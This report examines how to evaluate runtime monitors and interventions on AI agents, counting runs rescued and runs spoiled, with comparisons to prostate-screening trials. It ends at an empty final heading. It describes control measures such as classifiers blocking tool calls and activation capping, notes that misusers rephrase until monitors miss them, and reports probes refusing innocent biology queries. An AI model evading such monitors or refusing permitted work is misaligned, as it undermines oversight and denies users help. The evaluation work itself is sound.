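# Counting harms as well as rescues when evaluating runtime safety interventions

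## Monitors, interventions and the comparison with medical screening

A runtime safety intervention is a step that software or a person takes to change what an AI system is doing while it is running. It follows an alarm from a monitor, which may be a small classifier, a fixed rule, a second language model, or a probe (a simple detector that reads the system's internal activity). The intervention can save a run that would have ended badly or spoil one that would have ended well. Evaluations that count only the faults a monitor detects leave out the spoiled runs. Medical researchers faced the same problem in cancer screening and addressed it by counting deaths and side effects in randomised trials. Much of that method suits AI monitoring, with some adjustment.

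### From a run to a response

Most of the research concerns agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step, the agent produces text or takes an action. The monitor scores that step, or the whole run so far, often by estimating the probability that the run will fail. If the score crosses a threshold, it raises an alarm, which triggers a response that the designers chose in advance.

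Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this chain in *The Intervention Paradox*. Their monitor was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on past runs to predict whether an agent would fail its task. When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The agent had 15 actions per task, and the system could intervene at most three times.

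Some monitors use rules and have no score. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small programming language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, when an agent tries to send money (the trigger), the program looks up whether the recipient is a verified family member (the check). If not, it pauses and asks the user to confirm (the enforcement).

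If a monitor has a threshold, lowering it produces more correct alarms and more false ones, so designers can set it according to what is at stake. *AgentTether* (2026) applies its most sensitive thresholds to destructive actions and its least sensitive ones to actions that only gather information.

### Responses, from mild to severe

The mildest response is a warning. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) gives the example of a message telling an agent that it has performed 14 exploratory operations in a row without progress and should devise a different strategy. The message uses 50 to 100 tokens, and the agent can ignore it. A stronger response is to undo a step the agent has already taken.

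The next intervention is to block a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call in the coding tool Claude Code and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the model usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking a person to approve actions.

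A developer can also alter the model's internal state. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in the neural activity of several models that tracks how closely the model keeps to its role as a helpful assistant. Capping the activity along that direction whenever it left its normal range roughly halved the rate of harmful responses and preserved performance on capability benchmarks.

The last two responses are to pass the decision to a person and to end the run. The robot-control design in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) includes the first, and also allows the controller to pause a robot without losing its place. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) ends the run before the agent's next call to the model, once the evidence of failure is strong enough. A poor rule can end runs that would have succeeded. *Your Agent Has a Genome* describes a rule that terminated long runs, which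 was switched off when deployment data showed that 97.4% of tasks going beyond 15 steps succeeded.

This order roughly reflects how much control each response takes away, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a response does. Adding a warning takes away less control than undoing a step, yet it did more harm when Vasudev and colleagues tested an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B on multi-step questions. The agent succeeded on 57.0% of the questions without a monitor, 54.7% when alarms undid a step, and 49.7% when alarms added a warning.

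### Four possible outcomes

To know what an intervention did, we have to compare how the run ended with how it would have ended without the intervention. This comparison has four possible results.

| | Ends well with the intervention | Ends badly with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Would have ended well without it** | Good either way | Harm |
| **Would have ended badly without it** | Rescue | Bad either way |

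"Harm" here means a run that the intervention spoiled, whether or not anyone was hurt. Some papers call this a disruption or a regression. What counts as a bad ending depends on the monitor's purpose. In most experiments that count both rescues and harms, a bad ending means that the agent failed its task. Task failure is easier to measure than a dangerous act, but the two may not behave in the same way.

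An average change in success can hide large numbers of both rescues and harms. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent doing simulated household tasks through text. They sometimes gave it an out-of-date description of its surroundings, then continued each run twice from the same saved state, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. Across 106 tasks, when the agent's information was out of date, the fresh look rescued 17 runs that failed without it and harmed 10 that succeeded without it. When the information was correct, it rescued 2 and harmed 6. Success rose by a net 6.6 percentage points in the first case and fell by 3.8 in the second, though the range of statistical uncertainty around each figure includes zero.

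### What the accuracy measures tell us

Most evaluations of monitors report accuracy, with measures taken from diagnostic testing. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic numbers. It tested several monitors, including one that raises an alarm when a simulated robot arm has gone too long without moving more than a centimetre between checks. On one set of tasks, 13.72% of runs failed. The monitor raised an alarm on 87.9% of the failing runs and 7.25% of the successful ones. For 10,000 runs, those rates give the following counts.

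| | Run fails | Run succeeds | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Alarm** | 1,206 | 626 | 1,832 |
| **No alarm** | 166 | 8,002 | 8,168 |
| **Total** | 1,372 | 8,628 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall or the catch rate, is the share of failing runs that set off an alarm, here 1,206 of 1,372, or 87.9%. Specificity is the share of successful runs that don't set off an alarm, 8,002 of 8,628, or 92.7%. The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that do, 7.3%. The base rate is the share of all runs that fail, 13.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, 1,206 of 1,832, or about 66%.

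Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same monitor watches a system in which only one run in 1,000 fails. Of 10,000 runs, 10 fail and the monitor flags about 9 of them, but it also flags about 724 of the 9,990 good ones. Roughly 1% of its alarms are correct, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes how well a monitor separates failing runs from successful ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful run, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is. In the robot experiment, every failed run hit the 220-step limit, so a score that measured only run length reached an AUROC of 1.000. When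 Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked only at the early part of each run, the AUROC of the lack-of-movement monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

Even honest accuracy figures leave the four outcomes unknown, because they don't measure what happens after the alarm. The 1,206 correct alarms in the table might all lead to rescues, or the response might come too late to rescue any of the runs. The 626 false alarms might all be harmless, or each might ruin a good run. The same catch rate and false-positive rate are therefore compatible with anything from 1,206 more good endings per 10,000 runs to 626 fewer. In the robot experiment, the response was to stop and restart the task. Based on the experiment's cost figures, this made a completed task about 28% more expensive than never intervening.

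Experiments with language-model agents have had similar results. The monitor that Vasudev and colleagues built had an AUROC of 0.94, but using it reduced the accuracy of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to about 38% on a set of questions. An agent running on GLM-4.7 lost no accuracy under the best setting. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor's risk score did not distinguish cases that called for different interventions. When the monitor put the risk of failure above 0.7, the best choice was to hand the task to an expert program in 46% of cases and to give up in another 48%, because even the expert was not worth its cost.

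A correct alarm can also be unnecessary. Karne (2026) points out in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that a monitor adds nothing when it flags a harmful request the model would have refused anyway. Such flags still raise the monitor's catch rate.

### Why medicine counts deaths and side effects

Screening healthy people for cancer usually finds more cancers, but some tumours grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The diagnosis is correct, but the patient gains nothing from it and may well be harmed by the side effects of treatment. Finding more cancers long seemed like success in itself, but that measure counts every overdiagnosed case as a success. A 2026 expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the aim of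 prostate screening as fewer deaths with as little overdiagnosis and overtreatment as possible.

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. It began in 1993, and NEJM Clinician describes it as widely considered the most credible of several trials of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69, in eight countries, either to repeated offers of a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate, or to a control group that received no invitation. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results after a median follow-up of 23 years.

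Prostate cancer screening increased diagnoses much more than it reduced deaths. *Overview of Performance Indicators of Prostate Cancer Screening Trials* reports that screening had found 4,957 cancers among the 72,890 invited men by 16 years. After 23 years, the invited group had 30% more diagnoses than the control group. About 1.4% of the invited men had died of prostate cancer, against 1.6% of the control group, a relative reduction of 13% and an absolute reduction of 0.22 percentage points. The programme averted one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited (95% confidence interval 306 to 943) and one for every 12 men diagnosed (8 to 26).

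The figure of 12 counts only the extra diagnoses that screening produced. Counting every diagnosis among the invited men, about 14% of whom received one at some point, would give more than 60 for each death averted. Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* puts the extra diagnoses at 27 per 1,000 men, and dividing that by the 2.2 deaths averted per 1,000 gives about 12. So for each man whom screening saved from dying of prostate cancer, roughly eleven others were diagnosed because of screening but did not avoid a death from the disease within the 23 years.

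The account should also include what those other men went through. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* notes that only 24% of the biopsies confirmed cancer. Treatment can leave men incontinent or impotent. Sensible Medicine also stresses that overall mortality was the same in both groups and concludes that detection does not prolong life. That inference is too strong, because the trial could not have detected a benefit of this size in total deaths. With about half the men dead from all causes, chance alone could shift the difference in overall mortality by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is as large as the whole effect on prostate cancer deaths.

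The balance also depended on when the researchers counted. After nine years the screened group had 7 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 men, and after 23 years it had 22 fewer. Between the 16-year and 23-year analyses, the number of men diagnosed per death averted fell from 18 to 12. Biopsies and operations cause side effects soon afterwards, but the deaths they may prevent would have come many years later, so an early count makes screening look worse than a later one does.

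### What carries over to AI

The basic accounting is the same as in medical screening. Evaluators compare outcomes with and without the programme, count the harms along with the benefits, and state who is in the denominator. AI researchers can make this comparison more easily in simulation, because they can save the state of a run and continue it both ways. Nobody can both screen a man and leave him unscreened, which is why the prostate trial needed so many men and so many years. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 128,340 such continuations, and in a check of 3,000 replays every one reproduced the robot's original movements exactly. Ordinary logs from a deployed system don't allow this comparison, since they record only what followed the action that the system took. Other differences make the AI case harder. Unlike tumours, people who want to misuse a model can keep changing their wording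 until the monitor misses them, so an error rate measured last month may no longer hold. The harms and benefits of AI monitors also often fall on different people, whereas a man who accepts a PSA test risks side effects in the hope of a benefit to himself. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for dangerous biology requests frequently flag innocent ones, because experts use the same vocabulary in their ordinary work. If the response is a refusal, the biologist goes without an answer while other people get the protection.

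## How many runs it takes to rescue one and to harm one

Doctors often describe a treatment by how many patients must receive it for one more to benefit. Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) introduced this figure, the number needed to treat (NNT), in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment*. It equals 1 divided by the absolute difference in risk between treated and untreated patients. The prostate trial averted one death for every 456 men invited, which is an NNT of 456. The same calculation works for AI interventions, but evaluators also need a matching figure for the runs that an intervention spoils. Both figures depend on which runs the evaluator counts.

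### The number needed to treat

*The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995) works through an example with drugs for high blood pressure. Among patients with moderately high blood pressure, about 20% of those on a placebo had a stroke within five years, against 12% of those on the drugs. The difference is 0.08, and 1 divided by 0.08 is 12.5, so a doctor would have to treat about 13 such patients for five years to prevent one stroke. Among patients with mildly high blood pressure, the drugs cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.9%. The relative reduction is 40% in both groups, but the number needed to treat (NNT) in the mild group is 167.

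An NNT is specific to the comparison it was calculated from. *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*, a review of how medical papers use the measure, notes that it varies with the patients' risk before treatment, the length of follow-up and the choice of outcome.

The same calculation gives the number needed to harm (NNH) when a treatment raises a risk. The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives an example where a risk increase of 0.0105 means one additional bad outcome for every 95 people exposed. In medicine, the NNH usually concerns a side effect while the NNT concerns the disease itself, so a doctor has to weigh two different kinds of event.

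An AI intervention can make some runs succeed that would have failed and others fail that would have succeeded. An ordinary number needed to treat (NNT) would reflect only the net difference. Suppose a drug prevented ten strokes in every 100 patients and caused two. The trial would find eight fewer strokes per 100 patients, an NNT of 12.5, and the stroke rates would not show that the drug had caused any.

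### Rescues, harms and the net effect

Vasudev and colleagues kept the two directions apart. They ran the same tasks with and without their monitor and calculated three rates. The failure rate, p, is the share of runs that fail without the intervention. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failing runs that succeed once the intervention is in place. The disruption rate, d, is the share of the originally successful runs that now fail. The share of all runs that the intervention rescues is p·r, the share that it harms is (1 − p)·d, and the success rate changes by

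p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Their paper does not calculate NNTs, but dividing 1 by each of these quantities gives them. The table lists the NNTs for two of the paper's experiments, both with an agent running on Qwen-3-8B.

| | Formula | Household tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| **Runs compared** | | 150 | 100 |
| **Failure rate** | p | 89.3% | 42.0% |
| **Recovery rate** | r | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| **Disruption rate** | d | 56.3% | 19.0% |
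| **Runs per rescue (NNT for a rescue)** | 1 / (p·r) | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| **Runs per harm (NNH)** | 1 / ((1 − p)·d) | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| **Runs per net change (net NNT)** | 1 / (p·r − (1 − p)·d) | 21.4, for one more success | 25, for one more failure |

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Vasudev and colleagues report p, r and d as roughly 89%, 12% and 56% in a pilot study of 50 tasks. Those percentages fit 150 runs, three per task, with 16 rescues and 9 harms, or 10.7 rescues, 6.0 harms and a net gain of 4.7 successes per 100 runs. The questions come from HotPotQA, where an agent must combine facts from several documents. The intervention rescued 7 runs and harmed 11 when the agent attempted 100 questions once each.

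The denominator in the last three rows is every run with the monitor switched on, including runs in which it never raised an alarm.

### The break-even failure rate

An intervention raises the success rate only if it rescues more runs than it harms, so p·r must be greater than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p·(r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d / (r + d).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate, which is about 82% for the household tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time without help, so the intervention rescued more runs than it harmed. For the questions, the break-even rate is 53%, but the agent failed only 42% of the time, so the intervention harmed more runs than it rescued.

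The intervention spoiled more than half of the household runs that would have succeeded and rescued only about one in eight of those that would have failed. It still produced a net gain because 134 runs would have failed without it and only 16 would have succeeded.

Vasudev and colleagues mix counts and rates when they explain their results. They write that d/r is below 1 in every ALFWorld case without a loss, because recovered runs outnumber disrupted ones. This is true of the counts in the pilot (9/16 = 0.56) but not of the rates as they define them (56%/12% ≈ 4.7). They also advise developers not to intervene when d/r is above 1. Applied to the rates, that advice would rule out the intervention in their own example of a case where it helps. The condition p > d/(r + d) avoids this ambiguity.

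The formula also shows why an NNT measured on a weak agent can mislead about a strong one. Suppose the pilot's recovery and disruption rates stayed the same but the agent failed only half its tasks. Every 100 runs would then contain 6 rescues and 28 harms, or one additional failure in every four or five runs. In medicine, Cook and Sackett offer a shortcut for patients at lower risk, which is that halving the risk doubles the NNT if the relative benefit is constant. The shortcut holds for rescues here, but harms become more common as failures become rarer, because more of the runs would have succeeded without the intervention. A developer who replaces an agent with a better one has to measure rescues and harms again, particularly as the disruption rate d can change too. For the same Qwen model, d was 56% on household tasks and 19% on questions.

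Failure rates can differ widely even on the same benchmark. Without a monitor, the agents in the Vasudev study succeeded on 6% to 16% of ALFWorld tasks. In the ALFWorld study by Xiao and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 70.3% of 300 episodes without a recovery step, even though the researchers had given it faulty information in most of them. That agent ran on a different model and could take up to 64 actions, compared with 15 in the Vasudev study. A program that chose when to refresh the agent's information raised its success rate to 73.3%, or one more success for every 33 episodes.

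Dangerous acts are usually much rarer than failed tasks. If one run in 1,000 would end badly and an intervention rescued half of those, its harms would outnumber its rescues if it spoiled more than about one in 2,000 good runs. That comparison gives a rescue and a harm equal weight, but preventing a dangerous act may well be worth many failed tasks.

### Results for three agents

The full study covered three agents and three sets of tasks: 100 HotPotQA questions, 202 ALFWorld tasks and 30 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as finding information on the web. Vasudev and colleagues tested two interventions, undoing a step and adding a warning, each with the monitor's raw probabilities and with probabilities rescaled to correct for overconfidence. They trained the monitor on runs from HotPotQA and GAIA, but not ALFWorld, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on separate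 HotPotQA and GAIA tasks.

The table gives each agent's success rate without the monitor and, in brackets, the change in percentage points under the worst and best of the four settings.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen-3-8B** | 57.0% (−7.3 to −2.3) | 18.9% (−10.0 to −4.4) | 5.8% (+1.1 to +2.8) |
| **GLM-4.7** | 70.3% (−3.7 to 0.0) | 34.4% (−11.1 to −3.3) | 14.7% (−1.3 to +1.1) |
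| **MiniMax-M2.1** | 64.0% (−29.3 to −25.5) | 46.7% (−34.4 to −30.0) | 16.1% (−0.8 to +0.5) |

The evidence of harm is strong. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, even the best setting must have harmed at least 25 of every 100 runs, and more if it also rescued some. The paper reports 7.3 disruptions per recovery for this agent, but its pooled counts of 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries match neither that ratio nor the size of the losses, so the success rates are more reliable evidence.

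The evidence of benefit is much weaker. The best result, a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, amounts to one more success in about 36 runs. Because the researchers compared four settings, their correction for multiple tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125. The one-sided p-value for this gain was 0.014, which narrowly misses that threshold. They treat the gain as an indication of direction, not a precise estimate, which seems right.

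Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tested software that sends an agent reminders or advice when it repeats itself or gets stuck. They gave 90 bug-fixing tasks to agents running on three models. When the software correctly spotted a long unproductive stretch, the agents made a real change of approach in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on the kind of help, but they fixed about the same share of bugs as they did without help. In an earlier pilot, the messages had helped agents solve some tasks and caused them to fail others, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

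### Why a better monitor would not have been enough

Vasudev and colleagues found that most of the losses came from the response to an alarm rather than from false alarms. They tested this in several ways, mostly with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA.

The researchers first varied the monitor's alarm threshold between 0.4 and 0.9. Success stayed below the 57% achieved without the monitor at every setting, and was 3 points lower even at the best threshold, 0.7. They then undid steps at random, as often as the monitor would have. Success was 49%, compared with 51% when the monitor chose the steps at its usual threshold. Although the monitor ranks failing runs almost perfectly, it improved success by only about 2 points over random timing, which is within the experiment's margin of error. A monitor with 14 billion parameters, 23 times as many as the original, predicted failure no better. The researchers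 attribute this to a lack of varied training data.

Harms were concentrated at the start of runs. In every harmful case analysed, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps without intervention. One question asked whether John Updike and Tom Clancy had both published more than 15 bestselling novels. The agent had the right answer, yes, but after a single intervention it returned a line of code comparing two numbers, which counted as a failure. Interventions also rescued runs in which the agent answered too quickly. Asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, it first guessed Carter, but the interventions led it to do more research and find the correct answer, Seals.

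These cases suggest waiting a few steps before intervening, and on HotPotQA that helped. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53% success, nearly as high as the monitor achieved at its best threshold. On ALFWorld, waiting removed the benefit of intervening. Success was 5.8% with no monitor, 5.8% when the system added only late warnings, and 4.3% when it undid only late steps.

More informative warnings did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong, Qwen-3-8B's rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without monitoring. MiniMax-M2.1's rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

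Even a perfect monitor would leave most failing runs unrescued. The researchers calculated what would happen on HotPotQA if the system undid steps only in runs that were going to fail, so that d was zero. Success would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1, which gives NNTs of 13, 21 and 25 runs per rescue. Better detection can remove the harms, but the number of rescues still depends on r, and undoing a step rescued only 11% to 18% of the failing runs.

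For the same reason, a high failure rate does not guarantee that an intervention will help. The researchers also had Qwen-3-8B write software fixes in a single attempt, without testing or revising them. It failed 90% of the time, slightly more often than in the household pilot, but its attempts offered little that an intervention could improve. Warnings had no effect, and undoing the attempt lowered success by 2.2 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As r approaches zero, the break-even failure rate approaches 100%.

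When interventions disrupt too much, Vasudev and colleagues suggest running the agent twice and picking the better result. With a perfect judge, this would add 6.7 to 11 points on HotPotQA, more than a perfect monitor would. But when only one of two runs had succeeded, their actual monitor picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to think choosing between finished runs is easy. The method also doubles the computation, and it cannot help if a run does something irreversible before it finishes.

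### What a 50-task pilot can detect

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without an intervention before deploying it, estimating p, r and d, and going ahead only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. This test takes few runs and can catch a very bad intervention. A loss as large as MiniMax-M2.1's would mean about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

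Small effects are much harder to detect. In the ALFWorld pilot, 25 of the 150 runs changed outcome, 16 for the better and 9 for the worse. If rescues and harms were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the 150 runs cover only 50 different tasks. The researchers estimate that the full ALFWorld test, with 606 runs in each setting, could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. A pilot with a quarter as many runs would need a change of about 8 points.

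The disruption rate is the weakest part of the estimate because it rests on the 16 runs that succeeded without the intervention. The intervention spoiled 9 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. The recovery rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 19%. Combining the extremes gives a break-even failure rate between 64% and 91%. That range includes the agent's actual failure rate of 89%, so a cautious developer would not have deployed the intervention on this evidence.

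Undoing steps also helped in the full test, but by less than predicted. Across all 202 tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time without help. With that failure rate and the pilot's values of r and d, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points. The measured gain was 2.1 points with raw probabilities and 1.2 with calibrated ones, so one more success took about 47 or 87 runs, respectively, instead of the predicted 12 or 13. The paper at one point reports the full test's gain as 4.7 points, but that is the pilot's figure and contradicts the paper's own results table.

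A pilot this small has the opposite weakness when the agent rarely fails. At a 2% failure rate, 50 tasks will contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate r with any precision. Even if the intervention harmed none of the other 49 runs, the result would be compatible with a disruption rate of up to about 6%. At this failure rate, an intervention that rescued half of the failing runs would do more harm than good if it spoiled just over 1% of the successful ones, so a pilot with no observed harms could not rule out a net harm.

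A developer also can't safely assume that the results apply to other work. For example, Vasudev and colleagues did not test whether rates measured on questions would hold for coding, and they think it unlikely.

### Which runs to count

The same harm can look rare or common depending on which runs are counted. In the ALFWorld pilot, the intervention harmed one in 17 of all runs, but more than half of the runs that would have succeeded without it. A developer deciding whether to switch the monitor on needs the figure for all runs, while a user whose task is going well would care more about the figure for runs that would have succeeded.

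The recovery rate per failing run is easy to confuse with the success rate per intervention. Vasudev and colleagues describe GLM-4.7's 25% recovery rate as one in four interventions leading to recovery, but they calculated it as a share of failing runs. Some failing runs have several interventions and others have none, so the success rate per intervention could be quite different.

Another possible denominator is the number of cases in which the system intervened. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, show how much the choice of denominator can matter. They studied a single decision an AI model makes before using a tool: whether to call the tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. Their method, SAKIKO, checks the model's internal activity for signs of a particular mistake and, if it finds them, adds a fixed pattern to that activity to push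 the decision towards the right option.

In a test of the model Phi-3.5-mini on 548 decisions, the system intervened on 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones. It corrected 107 of the wrong decisions and made 52 of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of 55. The harmed decisions were 56% of the right decisions it intervened on and 20% of all 264 right decisions in the test.

Each rate implies a different NNT and NNH.

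| Decisions counted | Decisions per rescue | Decisions per harm | Decisions per net success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **All 548** | 5.1 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| **The 293 touched** | 2.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| **284 wrong for rescues, 264 right for harms** | 2.7 | 5.1 | – |
| **Touched only: 200 wrong for rescues, 93 right for harms** | 1.9 | 1.8 | – |

The last two rows have no net figure because their rescue and harm rates refer to different groups, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. In the last row, the intervention was slightly more likely to make a right decision worse than to make a wrong one better. It still produced a net gain because about two thirds of the decisions it touched had been wrong.

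The same intervention could help or harm depending on the request. Li and Li give the example of a model that is about to search for flights but is pushed to ask the user for more information instead. If the user forgot to give a departure city, the question is a rescue. If the request was already complete, the question is unnecessary and counts as a harm. If the user wanted something the tool cannot do, the model should have declined, so the intervention replaces one mistake with another, as happened in 46 of the 200 wrong decisions the system intervened on. Requiring more confidence before intervening did not solve the problem, since even at a threshold of 0.9 the system made more than half of the correct decisions it intervened on wrong.

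Li and Li recommend reporting broken decisions both as a share of all correct decisions and as a share of the correct decisions the system touched, along with the raw counts. A system that rarely intervenes will do well on the overall figure even if it breaks most of the correct decisions it touches. Their preset approval test limited the overall figure to 5%, and Qwen3-8B passed with no broken decisions among 211 correct ones. But the system had touched only 6 of those 211, and zero out of 6 is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Showing that the rate was below 5% would have required at least 59 touched decisions with none broken. On Gemma-2-9B, the system broke 1 of the 11 correct decisions it touched, or 9%, and still met the overall limit. Li and Li did not demonstrate a rate below 5% among touched decisions for any model they tested.

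## How to tell whether the intervention caused the change

To count the rescues and harms in the previous section, evaluators need to know how each run would have ended without the intervention, but a live run has only one ending. If a monitor blocks an action and the agent then finishes its task, it might have finished anyway. Evaluators have to infer what would have happened without the intervention, and some ways of doing so are much more reliable than others.

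### Study designs, from strongest to weakest

The most reliable design is to continue each run from a saved state both with and without the intervention, as researchers did in the household and robot-arm experiments. The two branches share everything that happened before the alarm, so earlier events can't explain a difference in how they end. This requires restoring the agent's surroundings as well as the agent, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. For example, a developer can't undo the effects of an email that an agent has already sent to a real customer.

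In a live system, the next best design is to randomise. At the first alarm in a run, the software picks at random whether to respond or do nothing, and keeps to that choice for the rest of the run. With enough of these runs, the two groups will be alike on average, so the difference between their success rates measures the net effect of responding. A developer could hardly ignore suspected dangerous acts for an experiment, but could still randomise between two responses, such as blocking the action and asking the user. That would show which response works better, but not how either compares with doing nothing.

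Silent monitoring, in which the monitor records alarms but nobody responds, provides weaker evidence. Reviewers check later how the runs went. Intervening could have rescued at most the flagged runs that ended badly and harmed at most those that ended well. Yang and colleagues studied excessive exploration, an unproductive habit of coding agents, only by reviewing finished runs. A first screen of 1,350 runs flagged 3,191 suspicious steps, and closer review confirmed 799. Responding to every flagged step would have meant about three unnecessary interruptions for each justified one, but the review could not show whether any interruption would have changed a run's outcome.

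The weakest design compares success rates before and after a developer switches the intervention on. Users, tasks and the model may all have changed in the meantime, and scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times in each of twelve set-ups. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same set-up ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A three-point gain after a developer switches on a monitor could therefore be random variation.

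### Why two separate runs mislead

An evaluator who can't save states may run each task from the beginning twice, once with the intervention and once without, and count the tasks whose result changed. Suppose the agent succeeds at every task half the time and the intervention does nothing. A quarter of the tasks will fail without it and succeed with it, which looks like a rescue, and another quarter will do the reverse, which looks like harm. If a task succeeds with probability q, a useless intervention will appear to rescue it with probability q(1 − q) and to harm it with the same probability. At a success rate of 90%, each of these probabilities is still 9%.

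Real agents vary enough between runs for this to matter. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so 37.4% of tasks had mixed results. When five attempts at a task have mixed results, between 40% and 60% of the possible pairs disagree. Two separate runs of this agent would therefore disagree on 15% to 22% of tasks, producing about 7 to 11 false rescues per 100 tasks and as many false harms. Scores on a single task can also vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

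Single runs are hard to interpret because results vary even without an intervention. When Yang and colleagues gave coding agents brief reminders, 15 of 270 attempts passed where the agent had failed without them, and 11 failed where it had passed. They ran each combination once, and they caution that such differences mix the effect of the reminders with ordinary variation. In the household pilot by Vasudev and colleagues, the intervention appeared to spoil 9 of 16 successful runs, but an agent that succeeded by luck on one attempt in nine would fail most of those tasks on a second attempt even without the intervention.

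### Fixed seeds, repeated runs and sham interventions

One remedy is to fix the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, so that a rerun makes the same choices, but this is hard to achieve. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at a temperature of zero, a setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. A fixed seed also cannot keep two branches the same once the intervention has added text to one of them. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, agents' runs typically diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

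A fixed seed can also hide how fragile a result is. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied a benchmark in which an agent has access to a malicious tool and the attack succeeds if the agent uses it. A seed in the programming language determined the order in which the agent saw its tools. Repeating a run with the same seed gave identical results. Using a different seed changed up to 17% of an agent's results, although its overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points. For one agent, a defence appeared to reduce the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under another.

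Repeated runs deal with chance more directly. The evaluator continues each saved state several times with the intervention and several times without it, then compares the success rates. In the coin-flip example, both rates approach 50% and the false rescues disappear. A single state still needs many runs, since even ten continuations each way leave a standard error of about 22 points. Averaging over many tasks helps much more. Bounite and Iklassov added an artificial three-point effect to their data and repeated the comparison 2,000 times. Averaging six runs per side, each with a different tool order, detected the effect every time. For the agent most sensitive to tool order, comparing single runs detected it 29.5% of the time.

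Repeated runs can show that an intervention changed something, but not which part of it mattered. To test that, evaluators can use a sham, which interrupts the run in the same way but leaves out the supposedly useful part. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran security agents with no message, a hint about which network services were which, or a sham message of the same length that gave no useful information. In a planned study of 92 task versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash found a piece of information it needed in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the sham. The effect reversed with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so even a carefully controlled result may not hold for other models.

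*CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a system for suggesting rare-disease diagnoses, includes what is in effect an accidental sham test. The researchers removed components that run only after the system has ranked the diagnoses, so the removals could not affect the ranking. Accuracy across 624 patients still shifted by up to 2.4 points, because each rerun sampled the ranking afresh. Someone who took the largest shift at face value would conclude that a component that only writes up the results was making the diagnoses worse.

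### What two success rates can and cannot establish
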